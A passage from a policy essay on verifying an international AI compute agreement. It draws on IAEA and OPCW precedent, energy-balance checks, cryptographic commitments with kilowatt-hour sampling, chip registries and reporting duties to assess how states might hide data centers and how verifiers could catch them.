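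Even at 83%, about one flagged state in six would be innocent. A flag is a good enough reason to ask for an explanation or an inspection, but a government would want more evidence before ending a treaty.

### From an inconsistency to a finding

The IAEA has a procedure for dealing with this uncertainty in nuclear inspections. Its analysts compare what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as trade data and news reports (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Facilities submit itemized lists of their nuclear material, which the agency checks against its own measurements. It draws conclusions about each state roughly once a year.

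If the IAEA finds a discrepancy, it first asks the state to explain it. The state may find an arithmetic mistake, supply a missing document or correct its declaration, which can resolve many inconsistencies.

If a state's explanation for a discrepancy isn't convincing, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask to visit the place in question. In countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider rights, they can visit undeclared locations to resolve an inconsistency, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. The agency normally has to let the state clarify the matter first. It can also request a special inspection under its standard agreement, as it did in North Korea after the country's 1992 declaration of its nuclear material.

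The agency's director general reports unresolved cases to its 35-country board. Under the standard agreement, the board can refer a case to the Security Council if it finds that the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The board doesn't have to prove that the state built a weapon or claim to know what caused the discrepancy, so a state can face consequences for a discrepancy that remains unexplained.

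Resolving a discrepancy can take years. In 2019, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found uranium particles at a site in Iran that the government hadn't declared as nuclear. They asked Iran about this site and others, and Iran refused access to two of them for several months in 2020. When Iran let the inspectors in, they took samples that also contained uranium particles. The IAEA judged several of Iran's explanations not to be credible, but its board didn't find Iran in breach of its obligations until June 2025.

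Questions can also remain open indefinitely when inspectors don't have enough access. From 2014 onwards, the OPCW raised 26 issues about Syria's chemical weapons declaration. By the end of 2024 it had resolved only seven, even though Syria had amended the declaration 20 times. Those amendments disclosed another production facility, four research facilities and work on six more chemical agents. Many of the original discrepancies therefore did point to concealment.

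After President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit more sites. From March 2025, inspectors visited 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed people who had worked on the program. In January 2026, they also received more than 50,000 pages of documents. The OPCW (2026) reports that at least two of the locations visited in 2025 could be sites that Syria should have declared. In both Syria and Iraq, inspectors had questions they couldn't settle from the declarations. Searches after a change of government found evidence of further omissions in Syria but no biological stockpiles in Iraq.

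An agreement on AI would need its own rules for who may ask questions and how soon a state must answer or grant access. Krawec considers mandatory hardware inventories unlikely in the short term because no international body has the authority to demand them. Such a body would also need the authority to follow up when an inventory or an electricity balance contained a discrepancy.

### The objection to Plan A

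*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay published by a project called Algorism, accepts that Plan A would make cheating visible but argues that someone must still interpret the evidence. When the amount of computing doesn't match the declarations, an official must decide whether someone has made an accounting error or is running a covert project. The essay points to Plan A's own appendix on how the plan could fail, which describes cases where monitoring works but regulators are too deferential, or leaders explain away warnings they don't want to believe.

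The essay accepts that Plan A can rely on incentives instead of good character for actions that inspectors can count. Each side's newest computers would be where the other side could reach and destroy them, so neither would gain by breaking the agreement. But the essay says that incentives can't stop an official from interpreting ambiguous evidence in a self-serving way. It proposes that decision-makers publicly commit to standards of conduct, including telling the truth and repairing the harm they cause.

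This is a fair description of the problem, and Iraq shows that biased interpretation can produce false accusations as well as missed warnings. The proposed remedy, a promise to be truthful, is less convincing because an official can sincerely misread weak evidence without knowing how often honest records produce the same discrepancy. It would help more to publish the test's error rates and agree in advance how large a residual must be to prompt a question or an inspection, though someone would still have to judge the state's answer.

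The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have replied to the essay, but discussions of its plan contain two partial answers. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's calculation that an AI trained on China's hidden 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade to give the country a decisive advantage. Officials therefore wouldn't have to resolve every small anomaly at once. They would still need to know that the hidden share was small, and they couldn't learn that from China's national electricity total.

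The second answer depends on technology that doesn't yet exist. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a post about the scenario, quotes its prediction that agreements will become more stable once reliable lie detectors let leaders prove that they aren't cheating. But the post also notes that AI systems will be poor at enforcement when the agreement starts, which is when officials would first have to interpret the discrepancies. Even with reliable lie detectors, a leader who refused the test would need an excuse, but refusing might not prove much, since a government could have other military secrets to protect or, like Saddam, want an enemy to remain uncertain about its weapons.

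## What would make consistent falsification harder?

A verifier would have fewer ambiguous discrepancies to interpret if an agreement gave it better records. Some of these records could come from foreign companies and governments, but the state would have to provide others, on terms that make them hard to change later.

### Records from exporters and suppliers

A state can't edit an exporting country's customs data, but a mismatch between the two countries' annual totals could have an innocent explanation. An agreement could therefore ask exporting countries for the date, ship, tonnage and energy content of every coal cargo. Sellers usually have coal tested before it leaves because the price depends on its energy content, and the test results would help the verifier calculate how much electricity the coal could produce.

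With these records, a verifier could catch a state that understated its fuel imports, but not one that understated the output of its own mines, or one that reported all its coal and lied about who used the electricity.

Shipping data from fuel exporters would do the most to make consistent falsification harder. However, the inspected state could buy its extra coal from a country outside the agreement. To prevent this, the agreement could require the state to import fuel only from countries that share their shipping data, though the state might then lose its cheapest supplier. China mines most of its own coal, so it would lose little under this requirement, but the verifier would also learn little from the shipping data.

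Delivery lists from turbine and transformer makers could reveal a power plant that the state has left out of its records, such as a private gas plant next to a data center. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Their biggest models produce more than 500 MW each, so two could power a 1 GW site. If a maker had delivered two of these turbines and the state had declared no plant containing them, the verifier could ask where they were.

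Inspectors could also ask to see a large transformer at the factory that supposedly bought it, and check its serial number. This would require the state to let them into the factory and the maker to disclose a customer's orders. Chinese state-owned companies make their own turbines and transformers, so foreign makers' lists would miss much of the equipment in China. Transformers also last for decades, so a state could take one from a closed steelworks.

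*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests looking for purchases of generators and cooling equipment in public tender databases. These databases are less useful than manufacturers' lists, because a government wouldn't advertise for bids to supply a secret project.

Filings with foreign stock exchanges could expose some false accounts of who used the electricity. In the earlier example, the state hid a data center by adding almost 600,000 tonnes to its reported aluminum output. If every smelting company in the country were listed abroad, the output in their annual reports would total less than the official figure. The state could avoid this by inventing an unlisted smelter or taking its companies off foreign exchanges. In August 2022, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including the oil company PetroChina and the aluminum producer Chalco, announced they would leave the New York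 Stock Exchange, though they kept their listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai.

Satellite estimates of power-station output and sealed meters at the stations would serve the same purpose, as physical measurements that the state can't rewrite.

### Committing to records before the verifier chooses

The verifier can at least make later changes detectable in records that only the state holds. Harack and colleagues describe how a state can commit to private data without revealing them. The state runs each record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short code. In practice, nobody can work back from the code to the record or find a different record that produces the same code.

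The state gives the verifier only the codes. When the state later reveals a record, the verifier recomputes its code and compares it with the original. If the state has changed even a single digit, the codes won't match. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash functions at once, in case someone finds a weakness in one of them.

A state could do this every month with the meter readings of all its electricity customers. It would first need to add a long random number to each record. A small factory's monthly reading might have only a million plausible values. Without the random number, a verifier could compute the codes for all of them on a laptop and see which one matched.

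The state must hand over all the codes before the verifier chooses which records to open. The verifier then draws a random sample and checks those records in detail, for example by visiting the customers. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier opens n of them, the chance of opening at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, the probability P that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Opening 300 records works almost as well with ten million customers as with 100,000, and the other records stay private.

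But a state may need to falsify far less than 1% of its records. If it lists one secret data center as a smelter among 100,000 customers, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including it.

Financial auditors have a similar problem when one large false invoice is mixed in with thousands of small ones. They can sample dollars instead of invoices, so that an invoice for $1 million is a thousand times as likely to be chosen as one for $1,000. An energy verifier could sample kilowatt-hours in the same way. The state would list its customers in a fixed order and include a running total of electricity use in each record. The verifier would pick a random number between zero and the national total, and the state would open the record of the customer who used that kilowatt-hour.

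Plan A's median covert load would be about 0.16% of China's electricity use. The table shows how much this kind of sampling helps.

| What is false | 100 draws | 300 draws | 1,800 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of records | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| One customer in 100,000, sampled by customer | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.16% of electricity, sampled by kilowatt-hour | 15% | 39% | 95% |

Dividing the load among thousands of invented households wouldn't help the state avoid detection, because the number of false kilowatt-hours would stay the same. With 1,800 draws, the verifier would very likely pick at least one false kilowatt-hour, whereas a test of China's national total with a 1% error would flag the same load only 7% of the time.

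This method can catch a state that assigns the electricity to the wrong user, which fuel and customs records can't do. But it samples only the kilowatt-hours listed in the state's records, so it would miss any electricity the state leaves out entirely. The verifier would still need records held by outside parties to check the total.

The inspections would be a heavy burden. The OPCW made 200 routine visits to industrial sites worldwide in 2024, and 1,800 draws could mean several times as many visits in one country. There would be somewhat fewer visits than draws, because the largest customers would be drawn repeatedly.

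The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of itself. Random sampling would therefore need a separate right of access that didn't depend on a vote.

The verifier also needs to know that the hidden readings add up to the published total. Ordinary hash codes can't show this, but a type of code called a Pedersen commitment can. The code for a reading a is gᵃhʳ, where g and h are fixed public values and r is a secret random number. Multiplying the codes for two readings gives a code for their sum:

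gᵃhʳ × gᵇhˢ = gᵃ⁺ᵇhʳ⁺ˢ

The state can reveal the totals of the readings and of the random numbers, and the verifier can check both against the product of the codes without seeing any customer's reading. The state must also prove that no reading is negative. Otherwise it could cancel out a year of electricity use by a 1 GW data center by inventing a customer with a reading of −8.76 TWh.

The idea of revealing selected records in this way predates the debate about AI. Fetter and Rusek's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* summarizes a 2005 study by a US National Academy of Sciences committee, which found that cryptography already common in banking could let countries give one another selective access to sensitive information about their nuclear weapons.

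### What a commitment can't prove

A matching code proves that the state hasn't changed a record since it handed over the code, but not that the record was true when the state wrote it. A government that planned ahead could hand over codes for false readings from the first month, and every code would match.

Commitments are more useful against a state that changes its figures after the verifier finds a problem. For example, a state that had already committed to monthly stock figures for each power station couldn't explain missing coal imports by raising its reported stocks. It would have had to guess beforehand which figures the verifier would question and falsify all of them.

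The state could also keep a second set of accounts that the verifier never sees. Harack and colleagues point out that even if a state proves that one government information system works as described, it may be running another in secret. To reduce this risk, the verifier could ask for commitments to the data that controllers use to run the grid, since false readings in that data would cause practical problems. But this would help little if the controllers believed that the data center was a smelter.

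### Whether long histories are hard to forge

Nuclear inspectors have long asked for old operating records because a forger must make many details agree. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) describes how inspectors could check a state's declared production of plutonium and enriched uranium against the original logs of reactors and enrichment plants, and then against records of mining, uranium purchases, fuel manufacture and electricity use. This is similar to cross-checking an energy balance.

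Fetter didn't think such a comparison would be enough. He wrote that inventing a consistent operating history isn't easy, but that people who knew the plant well could do it. Tests of paper and ink, like those in South Africa, can show that an old document is authentic but not that its figures are true. Fetter also warned that officials could alter computer files without leaving a trace.

One of his examples closely resembles listing a data center as a smelter. A state that had made weapons-grade uranium could report its uranium supply truthfully but claim to have made reactor fuel, in an amount that would have required the same natural uranium and enrichment work. The depleted uranium left at the plant wouldn't necessarily reveal the lie, since making either 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel could leave 1,000 kilograms of it.

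Ten years of hourly output from one generator is about 87,600 figures. Someone forging them by hand would probably make mistakes, but a computer program could produce them in seconds and make them agree with the fuel accounts. A long digital history is therefore harder to falsify mainly because it has to match more records held by outsiders, such as ten years of an exporter's shipments.

An agreement could make historical records harder to forge by requiring the state to commit to its archives as soon as negotiations begin, before it knows which years or power stations the verifier will examine. The committed archives would also give the verifier a baseline for year-on-year comparisons. However, a state that already had a secret data center might have falsified its archives before committing to them.

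Fetter's solution was to look for physical evidence. Neutrons in a running reactor turn traces of nickel and calcium in its permanent parts into radioactive forms that last for thousands of years. Inspectors can measure these to estimate, to within about 10%, how many neutrons the reactor has produced and so how much plutonium it could have made. The test can confirm a plant's total activity, but not whether the operators used the neutrons to make plutonium or tritium, another bomb ingredient.

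A coal-fired power station also leaves ash, and inspectors could compare the ash heaps with the station's fuel records. If a tenth of the coal is ash, burning 3.4 to 4.1 million tonnes a year to power a 1 GW data center would leave 340,000 to 410,000 tonnes of it. However, ash content varies, and many stations sell their ash to cement makers.

The Academy's study lists audits of records and nuclear archaeology among the tools for finding hidden nuclear material, but according to Fetter and Rusek, it concluded that China might confidently hide enough for tens of weapons and Russia enough for hundreds. Several hundred weapons' worth is less than 1% of the world's stock of this material. A small percentage of China's electricity can likewise be enough for a serious violation.

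### Counting chips instead of electricity

A verifier looking for AI data centers can also count AI chips. In a large country, this narrows the margin of error much more than checking electricity totals, because electricity has many uses and AI chips have few besides AI. A 1% error in China's electricity total is 104 TWh a year, enough to run about 9 million H100s, while a 1% error in Epoch AI's count of the world's frontier AI chips is only about 200,000 chips.

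Even an incomplete chip count leaves less room to hide electricity use than China's electricity total does. Epoch traced all but 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If all 4.5 million were H100s running in secret, they would use about half of that 104 TWh.

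Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking just for large sites. A state-controlled company could appear in the sales records as an ordinary buyer and then move its chips to a secret building.

Plan A's claim that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips is much more ambitious. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips would be in data centers too large to hide, and that investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Governments could demand records that Epoch's researchers couldn't see, so today's lower figures don't refute the claim. But nobody has yet shown that a government can trace chips this completely, and the estimate depends on the companies keeping honest records.

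Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip and server makers. They expect that even a classified government project will have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. International inspectors might check only samples of the sales data, which would limit how much commercial information the companies had to reveal. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for international verification of clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, whereas they give power monitoring that rating only for clusters of 10,000 or more.

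Whether sales records are held outside the control of the state being checked depends on who is checking whom. Nvidia's records of sales to China give an American verifier a good check on Chinese declarations. A Chinese verifier examining the United States could trust Nvidia's records less, because the American government could order the company to lie. China could compare those records with the records of Nvidia's suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies, two of them South Korean, make the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's AI chips need. An H100 contains five working stacks of this memory, so a million unreported H100s would leave about five million stacks to account for. Neither country could use this check as easily on chips made entirely inside the other.

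A registry that records each chip's unique identity and owner would make it harder to move or swap chips after the first count. Harack and colleagues say that if the registry needed only occasional updates, inspectors could mark the chips with adhesive glitter and photograph it. Each patch of glitter has a random pattern that is hard to copy, so an operator couldn't easily show inspectors the same chip at two sites.

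Electricity accounts can still help with chips that sales records miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Others may have been resold several times or reported as broken. If sales records show that a country bought 3 million H100s and its declared data centers contain 2 million, the verifier needs to know what happened to the other million. They would draw 1.3 GW if they were all running, and nothing if they were scrapped or in storage. That load would stand out clearly in the accounts of a 120 TWh grid if the verifier could check total supply, but it would not stand out on China's grid.

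On a small grid, electricity accounts can be more precise than chip counts. A 1% error in a total of 120 TWh corresponds to about 105,000 H100s, roughly half the 200,000 in a 1% error in the world chip count.

For the United States and China, energy accounting is therefore secondary to chip accounting and is best used to direct inspectors to particular customers. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a secret data center. Such visits would catch the false account in the earlier aluminum example without any statistical test.

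According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if an agreement reliably controls new chips, verifiers need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Experience with nuclear programs suggests that this initial search will be the hardest step. Fetter and Rusek report that American intelligence has a good record of detecting programs to produce nuclear material, but that stocks a state already holds are much harder to find. Hidden chips resemble those stocks, except that they must draw power to be useful.

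### Industrial and military secrets

Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence sources and therefore easier to share. Harack and colleagues warn that detailed information about a power grid is strategically valuable. Both can be right because they describe different levels of detail. A national total reveals little, but a list of the largest customers and their substations would help an enemy choose targets. Hourly readings from a military base could show when its activity increased.

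Companies also have secrets to protect. Electricity is one of the main costs of making aluminum, so a rival could estimate a smelter's profits from its electricity readings. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data center would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive just by looking. But random visits to electricity users would also take inspectors into chemical plants and weapons factories, where they could learn much more.

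Limiting what the verifier's staff can see would reduce these risks. Baker and colleagues describe options for checking confidential data that range from telling auditors only whether the state has complied to letting them see as much of the intermediate results as they like. If the auditors learned only that the state hadn't complied, the verifier would know that some records didn't match but not which ones, so it couldn't ask the state to explain a particular cargo or customer.

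A state might also demand that inspectors stay out of its military sites. If the agreement exempted these sites, the state could put a hidden data center on an army base. Even if the agreement capped the exempt sites' total electricity use, a cap of 1 TWh a year would still leave enough for about 88,000 H100s, and large armed forces use much more than that for ordinary purposes. The verifier would therefore need some way to inspect part of a base without seeing the rest.

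Who receives the information matters too. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's duty to protect commercial and industrial secrets and the criminal penalties its staff can face for leaks. Under their draft agreement, however, the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. A third country might hesitate to send both governments a map of its electricity users.

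### Making reports compulsory

A state can avoid all these comparisons if it stops publishing its figures. Russia stopped releasing detailed customs statistics in April 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its oil production figures a year later. Analysts could still estimate much of its trade from tanker movements and other countries' customs data, but they had no comparable substitute for records of what happened inside Russia.

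Governments publish most energy statistics voluntarily or under arrangements with weak penalties, so a state that stops publishing them isn't necessarily violating anything. An AI agreement would need to list the tables each state must supply, define every category, set deadlines and specify what happens when a table doesn't arrive. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, or treat it as a sign of a more serious one. The verifier could then act on a missing report without proving that it would have revealed a data center.

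Deadlines for answering questions would also make forgery harder. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to clarify the matter. Five days is enough to find a genuine coal invoice but leaves little time to persuade a foreign exporter to forge one. An honest ministry collecting documents from hundreds of mines might need longer, so the verifier couldn't treat every late answer as suspicious.

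A state could still leave the agreement, but the draft expects it to give 12 months' notice and help reassure the others during that time. If the state had 500,000 hidden H100s and ran them at half speed for those 12 months, it could perform almost 8,000 times as many operations as the draft allows in one training run. The duty to report would therefore have to continue throughout the notice period.
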